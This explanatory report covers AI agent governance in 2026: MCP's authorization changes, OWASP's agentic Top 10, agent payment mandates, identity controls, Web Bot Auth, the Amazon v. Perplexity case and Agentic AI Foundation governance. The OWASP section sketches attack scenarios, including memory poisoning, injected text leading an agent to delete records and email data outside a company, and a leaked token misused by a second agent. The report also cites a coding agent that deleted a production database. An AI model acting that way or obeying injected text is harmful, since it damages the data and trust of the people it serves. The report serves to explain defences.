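By its fifth release, on July 28, 2026, MCP belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation. When the maintainers announced the release candidate, they called it the largest revision since launch. Most of the changes concern scale. MCP used to open each connection with a handshake and then maintain a session, which tied a client to one machine. Now every request carries the information needed to handle it, so any machine in a data centre can answer.

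The access rules changed less. A client may deal with many MCP servers, each with a different authorization server, and a dishonest authorization server could trick the client into handing over a code that an honest one had issued. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog, authorization servers SHOULD identify themselves in their responses, and clients MUST compare that identity with the server they started with before using the code. Clients cannot make this check if the authorization server omits its identity. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never use one server's credentials with another.

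Other changes suit agents that work for hours. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata reviews six authorization changes and explains that the new text describes how clients can request refresh tokens from OpenID Connect-style authorization servers. The text also clarifies that a client should keep its earlier scopes when it asks for more. This saves the user from approving the same thing twice, but an agent's permissions tend to grow during a job. Tabata stresses that none of the six changes is a new idea in OAuth. MCP's rules still concern a client's access to a server, and separate proposals address how one agent should delegate authority to another.

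Dropping sessions gave server developers more work. A server that has to remember something between calls now issues its own reference, which the client sends back as ordinary tool input, and the developer has to make sure that one user can't use another's. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* warned more broadly that the revision moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. An IETF Internet-Draft by Mohiuddin exaggerates in asserting that MCP has no binding security requirements at all. The authorization rules contain many MUSTs, although they bind only those who choose to support authorization.

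Another complaint in 2026 was that MCP lacked standard tracing and logging, without which it is hard to reconstruct what an agent did. The July revision partly addresses this by documenting a common way to attach a tracking number to each request, using the conventions of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source monitoring system. If every service passes the number on, an investigator can trace a wrongly booked ticket from the assistant to the airline. The maintainers also deprecated MCP's own logging feature, which servers used to send log messages to clients, and referred developers to OpenTelemetry or their programs' ordinary error output. The changelog does not require anyone to record which tools an agent called or who approved the calls.

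## OWASP turns agent risks into checklists, 2025 to 2026

MCP's access rules govern how a client gets a token for a server. How much an agent should be able to do with that token is a separate question, and much of the published advice on it comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose contributors are mostly volunteers. OWASP's documents are free, and it cannot make anyone follow them.

### How a list of web flaws got into audits

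OWASP's original Top 10, which dates from 2003, lists the most serious kinds of security flaw in web applications. OWASP wrote it to make developers aware of common mistakes, and it has no test procedure or pass mark. Other organisations gave it force. The payment card industry's security standard, which shops that take cards must meet, cited OWASP's guidance as an example of good coding practice, so the assessors who checked shops had a reason to ask about it. Software buyers put the list into contracts and questionnaires, where citing ten familiar flaws is much easier than writing a full specification. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* now calls the Top 10 lists "a common baseline in security programs".

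OWASP is famous for the short list, but it also publishes a much longer Application Security Verification Standard for people who need requirements they can test. It has started work on an AI version of that standard.

### From a catalogue of threats to ten entries

OWASP's first list for AI, in 2023, covered applications built on large language models (LLMs). The 2025 edition has an entry called "excessive agency", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the gap between what a system was meant to do and what its permissions let it do. The gap usually arises because developers grant broad permissions for convenience during prototyping and never withdraw them.

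In February 2025 OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published a separate catalogue of threats to agents. The updated version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), sorts them by questions about the agent's design, such as whether it relies on stored memory or uses tools, and illustrates each with short attack scenarios. In one, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In another, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory lists chartered flights as free. The catalogue also warns about combinations. Each tool may enforce its own restrictions correctly, and an agent can still fetch confidential data with one tool and display it through another. (For a fuller method of finding such threats, OWASP refers readers to MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, but does not use it, partly because formal methods can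 put newcomers off.)

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in December 2025, and four of its entries directly concern permission. The summary below draws on Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a newsletter by a member of the list's review board.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Some of the defences OWASP recommends |
|---|---|---|
| ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | The agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for example to delete valuable data | Least agency and least privilege for tools; approval of individual actions; isolated environments for running tools |
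| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits authority that an agent has inherited or received from someone else | Permissions limited to one task and a set time; separate identities for agents; authorization of every action |
| ASI07, insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, alters or replays the messages that agents exchange | Digital signatures; unique session identifiers and timestamps |
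| ASI09, exploitation of human trust | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems expert or gives a convincing reason | Explicit confirmations; logs that nobody can alter |

The other six cover hijacked goals, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, failures that spread from agent to agent, and rogue agents.

### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege is an old security rule under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Tool misuse is hard to prevent with this rule because the agent already has permission for everything it does. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, gives the example of a tool that accepts the instruction "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text tricks the agent into treating current records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its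 permitted email tool to send the summary and the data outside the company.

OWASP therefore adds a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as granting an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) distinguishes least privilege, which concerns what an agent can access, from least agency, which concerns how freely it acts on that access. In the Lisbon example, least privilege would give the agent read-only access to a calendar and a card with a 900-euro limit. Under least agency, the traveller might let it compare flights unattended but require it to ask before paying, even for a ticket well under the limit.

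The principle is sensible, but it's hard to turn into a rule that a server can check. A company can list the accounts an agent can access, but it has no comparable unit for measuring autonomy. There is no agreed way to express "search freely, ask before buying" in an ordinary OAuth scope. How much autonomy is safe also depends on how reliable the model is and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. A developer who wants an agent to run overnight can always argue that the task requires it.

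### What a developer learns from one entry

Sotiropoulos illustrates identity and privilege abuse with a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. When the assistant hands over a task, the token leaks to a second agent that coordinates work and should have much less authority. An attacker sends a crafted request to the second agent, which then uses the inherited token to make a private repository public or delete it. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it has more authority than the person instructing it and can't tell that the instructions are illegitimate.

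A developer learns from this entry that the two agents should not share a token, that the second agent's permission should cover only its own task and should expire, and that something should check each action before it happens.

The developer still has to decide what counts as a task, and whether "time-bound" means five minutes or a month. The recommendation also does not specify a credential format for passing on part of the first agent's authority, or a way for GitHub to verify that the second agent received less. Two companies could follow the advice and still build agents that cannot recognise each other's permissions.

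Requiring a person to authorize every action brings back the risk that they will approve requests without thinking. OWASP's threat catalogue describes attackers who cause this by flooding people with requests. Software can make most of the checks instead, but someone has to write the policy it applies.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed the main standards and guidelines for agents' identities and similarly found that the Top 10 offers mitigation guidelines but does not "prescribe implementable authorization controls". They rated both the Top 10 and NIST's concept paper "directional". The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also calls OWASP's lists difficult to turn into working controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework in that report. One of Cisco's directors, who sat on the OWASP list's review board, had praised the list at its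 launch as "a thoroughly validated foundation".

On its page for the list, OWASP (2025) describes the Top 10 as "a clear starting point" for reducing risks; it never set out to write a protocol. Microsoft, for example, has matched its own products' controls to the entries, so Otsuka and colleagues go a little far when they conclude that practitioners cannot derive concrete controls from such documents. But their criticism holds for anyone who hoped to use the list as a permission standard, because another vendor would match different controls to the same entries.

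### Who makes the lists and who pays

Most of the people leading this work have jobs in the industry. At the launch in December 2025, Sotiropoulos was head of AI security at the IT company Kainos, and co-lead Keren Katz was a manager at Tenable, which sells security software. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. The launch announcement (OWASP, 2025) credits more than 100 contributors, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) refers to hundreds.

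An expert board reviewed the result. Sotiropoulos's slides list eleven members, six of whom worked for Cisco, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or Zenity, which sells security for agents. One came from NIST and two from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. The announcement also mentions a European Commission representative, but the closest match among the eleven is described as an adviser to the EU.

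It's less clear how the group chose the order of the entries. The slides say the aim was to combine real incidents with expert views, but neither they nor the launch announcement describes a vote, a weighting or a dataset. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks are "not theoretical" and name an incident for six of the ten entries. The tool misuse example involves Amazon's coding assistant Q, and the rogue agents example is the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database. They name no incident for the other four, which include identity and privilege abuse.

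The next LLM list, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 2026, is based on firmer evidence. In a statement OWASP (2026) published, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, stayed first.

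A similar exercise for the agentic list would be possible but messy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorted 451 incidents into the list's ten categories and found that 350 belonged in more than one. A count per category would therefore depend a good deal on how the coder treats overlaps. The registry uses the categories only as an index, not as a measure of severity.

Companies that sell security products fund at least part of OWASP's AI work. OWASP started a sponsorship programme for this work in November 2024, with gold, silver and corporate levels. In March 2026, OWASP (2026) welcomed eight new sponsors, including the AI security firms NeuralTrust and Straiker. It also noted that larger security companies had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera, which Check Point acquired, and it took this as a sign of its frameworks' influence on the market. By September it was promoting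 an expanded directory of security products, along with its newest sponsors.

Some contributors use the list to market their products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* advertises "mitigation coverage across all 10" risks, which would include rogue agents and misplaced human trust. The entries have no pass mark, so a customer would struggle to disprove this claim. Another security company, HUMAN, used its congratulatory quote in the launch announcement to promote its product AgenticTrust.

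None of this makes the entries wrong. Likely buyers of these products, including JPMorgan and Airbus, took part in the public consultation, and OWASP's open licence lets anyone publish a corrected version. Commercial interest seems more likely to affect which remedies get attention. Vendors earn money every year from monitoring products, but nobody earns anything when a developer decides that an agent doesn't need an email tool. To its credit, OWASP still recommends least agency.

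### From checklist to requirement

The clearest evidence that companies are using OWASP's work comes from their products. Microsoft, which had two staff members on the review board, matches the list's entries to features of Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and Agent 365, its system for managing them. For the entry on rogue agents, for example, it says that an agent built in Copilot Studio cannot change its own logic unless someone republishes it. Fujitsu, a sponsor, told OWASP that it uses the project's mappings in developing its scanning tools for agents. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production. These accounts come from the companies and the project themselves, and many of Microsoft's features may well have existed without the list.

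The links to governments are looser. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI cyber security, which ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has since made a standard. An addendum on agents was in progress in January 2026. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued its own addendum on agents in October 2025. Otsuka and colleagues cite identity spoofing as "threat T9" in the Singapore addendum. OWASP's catalogue gives that threat the same number, so the agency probably borrowed from it. Both documents are guidance and don't oblige companies to follow the Top 10.

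Auditors can still adopt a checklist without a law, much as they did with the web list, if someone translates its entries into controls and someone else asks for proof that those controls are in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has begun that translation with a table that matches each risk in the 2025 LLM list to a control and an article of the EU's AI Act. Its controls for excessive agency include least privilege, approval of individual actions, spending budgets and an action log. Auditors can't test for "excessive agency" as a phrase, but they can check whether a log exists. In September 2026 OWASP released a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. NIST is drafting control overlays for AI systems that auditors could use more directly.

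Alongside the agentic list, OWASP launched an "adoption challenge" that offers certification to organisations that put the list into practice. Sotiropoulos also planned to map the list to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. If customers start asking for such certificates, the people who design the tests will decide how long a token can last and which actions need approval. So far there is little sign that customers make the agentic list a condition of purchase.

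In 2026 OWASP added documents that deal more directly with implementation. By March it offered a guide to building secure MCP servers. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* describes a separate Top 10 for MCP, and warns that the lists overlap and that none is a complete checklist. In September OWASP announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard but did not name the donor. The standard is meant to extend the guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement", meaning controls that operate while an agent is working and can stop an action before it takes effect.

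## Payment networks, identity vendors and websites set their own terms from 2025

Since 2025, several companies that process payments or run login systems or websites have written rules for agents into their existing systems, often before the IETF had finished a standard. These companies can decline a payment, withhold a token or block a visitor, while OWASP can only recommend, for example, that an agent ask before it pays.

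### Signed mandates for purchases

An online shop normally assumes that the customer pressed the "buy" button. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for cases where an agent presses it. AP2 records permission to buy in mandates, which are cryptographically signed so that any recipient can detect later changes. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may spend and from which card or account. It goes to the provider of the user's payment credentials, the card network and the merchant's payment processor.

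Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed one approves a particular purchase at a particular price. If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve it directly. Otherwise, they approve only the limits, and the agent later signs the closed mandates itself.

Suppose someone wants a single concert ticket for at most $300, and wants the agent to buy it by Friday without asking again. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide to version 0.2, lists limits that fit this job, including a range of amounts, a range of dates and the sellers the agent may pay. The purchase would go like this:

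1. Limits. The user signs an open checkout mandate for one ticket from approved sellers, and an open payment mandate for up to $300, valid until Friday. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves time for the task.
2. Offer. The agent finds a ticket for $280, and the seller signs the details of the checkout.
3. Purchase. The agent selects the open mandates that fit and signs closed ones for this ticket at $280. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the seller's signed checkout links the two. If anyone changes the price or the seat afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.
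4. Check. The seller verifies the checkout mandate, and the payment companies verify the payment mandate.
5. Receipt. The payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt either way.

If the ticket costs $310, no open mandate covers it, and the agent should stop and ask the user for a new one. A faulty or manipulated agent might still sign a $310 payment, and the signature would be genuine. But the payment companies can compare the amount with the limit the user signed, and they should reject the payment. The seller is less able to catch the mistake, because the limits AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines for the seller's record cover only merchants and items.

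Some of the protection still depends on the agent. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent chooses among several mandates. To prevent double payment, the agent must not create overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt showing an error, but a badly built agent could ignore this rule. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payments vendor ChainIT, points out that an agent with a valid signature can also overspend a total budget. A limit of "one ticket under $300" won't stop the agent from buying a seat with an obstructed view.

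The signed records protect sellers as well as buyers. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. If the agent pays $310, the customer can prove that it exceeded the limit. If it buys the bad seat for $280, the seller can prove that the customer agreed to a purchase of that kind. AP2's designers list the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who could be held accountable for a wrong purchase. The mandates provide evidence for such a dispute, but they don't determine who bears the loss.

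### The other payment protocols, and what moved to FIDO

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) later in September 2025. It standardises how an AI assistant communicates with a shop's checkout. The user confirms an order in the assistant, which then gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, for a limited time and up to a maximum amount. The shop doesn't have to examine a chain of mandates, but everyone has to trust the company that issues the token and enforces its limits.

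Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals with an earlier step, when the shop has to recognise the agent. Shops have long blocked bots, and an agent acting for a real customer looks much like any other bot. Under Visa's protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to the shop and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. The shop checks the signature against a public key. This helps the shop recognise the agent but doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong thing.

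Of the three, Google's AP2 has moved to an outside body. Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Mastercard contributed a companion specification called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how a user's consent is defined and communicated, while Verifiable Intent covers how others verify that consent as evidence.

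The FIDO Alliance named Google's and Mastercard's contributions as the initial foundation for its payment specifications. That foundation did not include ACP or Visa's protocol, although the sponsors of both have influence at FIDO. At launch, people from OpenAI, Google and the pharmacy company CVS Health chaired the group on how users delegate to agents, and people from Visa and Mastercard chaired the payments group. FIDO is neutral in that no single company owns it, but these chairs work for companies with a stake in the result.

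Google says in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it is donating AP2 so that a new owner will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, adds that the decision helps Google stay deeply involved in the field. Both reasons can be true. Google and OpenAI want people to start shopping in their assistants, and the card networks earn fees when agents pay by card.

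Their best argument for these rules is that someone must be able to reconstruct an unattended purchase. Kaushik notes that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators still have to determine what the user authorized and whether the agent stayed within that authorization. Without a signed limit, a customer who complains about the $310 ticket would have to rely on a chat history that the assistant's maker controls.

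### Identity vendors sell the off switch

Employers usually decide which software may use their company's data. They do this through an identity system, which lists employees and handles their logins. Microsoft and Okta both sell such systems and have extended them to agents.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own entry in the company's directory. An administrator can name a person responsible for the agent, grant it access to specific resources and set conditions on that access. Disabling the entry stops the agent from getting new tokens. If the agent used an employee's login instead, disabling that login would also lock out the employee.

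Okta's Cross App Access controls connections between applications. Suppose an employee's AI assistant wants to read the company calendar, which another firm provides. In the ordinary OAuth flow, the employee clicks "allow" on the calendar's consent screen, and the employer may never hear about it. Cross App Access puts the employer's identity system in the middle:

1. The employee logs in to the assistant through Okta.
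2. The assistant asks Okta for a signed statement that it may use the calendar on this employee's behalf.
3. Okta checks the administrator's policy and either issues the statement or refuses.
4. The assistant gives the statement to the calendar's authorization server, which returns an access token.

The administrator can withdraw the connection in one place, and Okta then stops issuing statements for it. A token that the calendar's server has already issued may keep working until it expires.

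The signed statement in step 2 follows an Internet-Draft that the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted, so competing vendors can support the same method. Okta's policy has no effect at the calendar company unless that company supports the method too. Entra Agent ID depends less on unfinished drafts because it combines published OAuth standards with Microsoft's own directory and policy system, which also makes it harder for a customer to move those policies to another vendor.

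Cross App Access also removes the consent screen. This spares employees some of the approvals that South expected them to give by reflex, but the employer now grants the permission, and the employee may not notice. That seems reasonable for a company's own calendar. Cross App Access does not help the Lisbon traveller, who has no administrator to grant permission.

Identity vendors charge companies for managing access, and they have more to sell if every agent counts as another identity. They can fairly reply that nobody can switch off an agent they don't know exists. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, count Entra Agent ID among the tools that are making it easier to identify agents. They add that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent, or whether whoever granted its authority had the right to do so. (They propose a legal registry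 of their own to fill the gap.)

### Web Bot Auth gives an agent a signature

Websites traditionally recognise a program by its user-agent string, a line of text the program sends to identify itself. Any program can copy another's string. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that is much harder to fake. The company behind an agent publishes a public key on its own web domain, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature.

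The site can then identify the company whose software is making the request. Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the person who sent the agent or show what that person allowed it to do, so it handles authentication and leaves authorization to the site.

Engineers at Cloudflare wrote early drafts of the method, and the IETF created a working group for it in 2025. The method uses an existing IETF standard for signing web requests. Cloudflare could start using the other parts before the IETF finished standardizing them, because it filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites and can check signatures on their behalf. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same method.

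Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and lets sites charge AI companies for access to their pages, so it profits when sites can tell automated visitors apart. Signing also helps users, because a shop that can recognise a well-behaved agent has less reason to block all agents, and a criminal can't easily pose as that agent. But signing is voluntary, and operators who expect a site to block their agent have good reason not to sign.

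### Amazon v. Perplexity

That problem is central to a lawsuit over whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to use a site that objects. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to have the Assistant identify itself in the user-agent string. That identification would have let Amazon block it.

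In October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf, accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

In an early ruling for Amazon on March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on an earlier case about Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had permission from the customers but not from Amazon, and she read the law as requiring Amazon's permission.

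On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned her order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), concentrating on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so they concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon with the Assistant's help.

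The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and the judges also worried that under Amazon's reading, customers who used the Assistant might face prosecution for helping Perplexity break it. In a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight Institute had raised a related concern, that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools (*Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

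The judges did not decide whose permission counts, because they decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. They limited the ruling to the evidence before them and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to change the answer. The ruling is preliminary and concerns one product, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes a little beyond it in concluding that Amazon can't use computer-crime laws against agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers could also fare worse. The judges added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

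Amazon says it is protecting customers from bad purchases and security risks, but the judges found its evidence weak. Amazon's witnesses said that the Assistant "may not select the best price", a harm the judges considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity says Comet stores customers' login details securely, according to Customer Experience Dive.

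Amazon also has money at stake. In 2025 Digiday put Amazon's advertising business, which depends on shoppers browsing the site, at $56 billion. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the sponsored listings. Amazon has launched its own shopping agents, and Perplexity calls the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competitor. Still, Amazon's best argument doesn't depend on its motives. A store that has to deal with refunds and hijacked accounts has a legitimate reason to know when software is using a customer's login.

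### Back to the terms of service

The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. New facts about those servers could matter because the August ruling depended heavily on the record. Miller (2026), in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, reported in May that the judge had set the trial for September 27, 2027.

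On September 20, with the trial still pending, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. Amazon blocked Muse without a signature or a court order, so a site that can detect an agent by other means may not need Web Bot Auth to keep it out.

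Other terms restrict how an agent works. Amazon added an Agent Policy to its seller contract in March 2026, setting requirements for software that uses its seller services. Digiday reported that Shopify, which provides software for many online shops, requires agents that buy for people to include a human review. An agent that completed an unattended purchase would break the shop's rules even if the customer had signed a valid AP2 mandate for it.

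## The Agentic AI Foundation takes over the main protocols, December 2025 to late 2026

Amazon can set terms for agents because it runs the store. MCP also had a single owner, and competitors that built on it had to hope Anthropic wouldn't change it to suit its own products. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a new fund inside the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for including written instructions for coding agents in a software project. The payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) reported that 40,000 open-source projects already used AGENTS.md.

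Membership grew fast. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members in February, tripling the total to 146. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put the total at 190 in May, and McDaniel's *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*, a report on the foundation's October conference, put it at 305. The members range from JPMorgan Chase and Huawei to Consumer Reports and the US Army.

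Agentgateway, a proxy that handles traffic between agents and tools, joined the foundation in June 2026. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, followed in August, so the foundation now houses both A2A and MCP. Agent Router joined in September. Bucknall and colleagues counted six projects in early October, and McDaniel reported ten later that month.

### What a membership buys

Companies join at one of three paid tiers. For companies already in the Linux Foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists platinum membership at $350,000, gold at $200,000, and silver at $5,000 to $75,000 depending on headcount. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates but cannot vote.

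The page also marks platinum membership as "Not Available". The charter caps the tier at eight members, and eight companies have filled it since the launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The cap matters because platinum members control nearly all the votes. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which manages the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. The gold members together elect one more, currently Zhong Wu of Shopify, and silver members have no seat. At list prices, the 22 gold members announced in February and May 2026 would pay a total of $4.4 million, compared with $2.8 million from the eight platinum members.

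Platinum members appoint everyone on the technical committee, which oversees best practices and the foundation's technical vision. Nalley, who works for AWS and chairs the governing board, points out in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that anyone can watch the committee's meetings. Members of every tier can join the foundation's working groups, including one on identity and trust. A silver member can therefore help draft a proposal on how agents prove who they are, but the groups can only submit proposals to the board and the technical committee.

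During a three-year "startup period", the charter also lets platinum members that have contributed projects veto charter amendments, new rules or policies, a higher platinum cap and the admission of more projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the holders of this veto, and any one of them can use it alone. They don't include Google, although A2A started there. If the period began at the launch, it will end in December 2028.

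### MCP's lead maintainers

The people who ran MCP before its donation to the foundation kept their powers afterwards, under a separate set of rules, and the foundation's board doesn't write the protocol.

Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both of Anthropic, head the Model Context Protocol project. They can veto any decision on the project, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. Programmers call this arrangement a "benevolent dictator for life", and the project's contributor rules describe the lead maintainer role as "held for life".

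The six core maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Kurtis Van Gent of Google, Clare Liguori of AWS and Paul Carleton of Anthropic. The two lead maintainers, both from Anthropic, also vote, so Anthropic employees hold at least three of the eight votes.

According to the governance page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), these maintainer positions belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. One reason given in the original governance proposal, from July 2025, was to prevent "capture by any single organization." Anthropic therefore can't replace a maintainer who leaves for a competitor. But the rule doesn't limit how many maintainers may share an employer, and Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight platinum companies.

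One of the lifetime lead maintainer posts already has a new holder. Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented MCP with Soria Parra, now has emeritus status, and in April 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Delimarsky was joining Soria Parra as a lead maintainer. Under the succession rules, the remaining lead maintainer chooses the successor. Soria Parra (2025) proposed those rules in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* four days before the foundation's launch, after rejecting an election as "potentially disruptive and slow".

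The same proposal allows only lead maintainers to suggest amendments to MCP's governance. Amendments then need approval from both the Linux Foundation company that holds the project and two-thirds of the core maintainers. Bucknall and colleagues write that any decision to increase accountability therefore rests with the two lead maintainers. That slightly overstates their power, because they can't adopt an amendment alone, but nobody else can propose one, and either of them can remove the core maintainers who vote on it.

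### One authorization proposal, from submission to release

Changes to MCP begin as Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). When Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the process in July 2025, anyone could submit a proposal, but a maintainer had to sponsor it before it could move forward. The sponsor reviews the text, presents it to the core maintainers and records their decision.

SEP-2468 is a small example. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, proposed what became the July 2026 rule that authorization servers should identify themselves to clients. The proposal went through in four months:

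1. Submission. Emily Lauber posted the proposal on March 25, 2026.
2. Sponsorship. Carleton, one of the core maintainers, sponsored it.
3. Decision. The core maintainers accepted it on May 5.
4. Specification text. An accepted proposal still needs final wording and a working implementation. The maintainers merged this one into the draft specification on May 17.
5. Release. The change took effect with the new version of MCP on July 28.

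Software vendors then had to check their products. Duende Software (2026), which makes authorization servers, told customers to confirm that their servers sent the identifier. Duende's servers send it by default.

MCP's maintainers moved faster than the OAuth working group, which took more than three years over OAuth 2.0, but they had less work to do. The IETF had already developed the identifier method and published it as RFC 9207, so they only had to decide whether to use it. They also chose a milder version that didn't make the identifier mandatory, although at least one researcher who had studied attacks by dishonest authorization servers wanted it to be.

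Carleton also co-wrote the proposal that brought Client ID Metadata Documents into MCP, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025). The proposal lists no sponsor. This probably isn't favouritism, since it dates from July 7, 2025, more than three weeks before the sponsorship process was public, but it does suggest that a fairly small circle shapes MCP's authorization rules. Delimarsky, for instance, co-wrote the authorization specification before becoming a lead maintainer.

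### How the foundation compares with its siblings

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues compared the AAIF with the IETF and two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) houses Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation houses a toolkit for building AI models. They based the study on charters, membership tiers and published governance rules, which show who is allowed to decide what but are much weaker evidence of how people have used their powers.

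Platinum members get one board seat each in all three funds, but the other tiers do much worse at the AAIF:

| Board seats for | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Two committee chairs and two elected programmers | One associate member and one technical council member |

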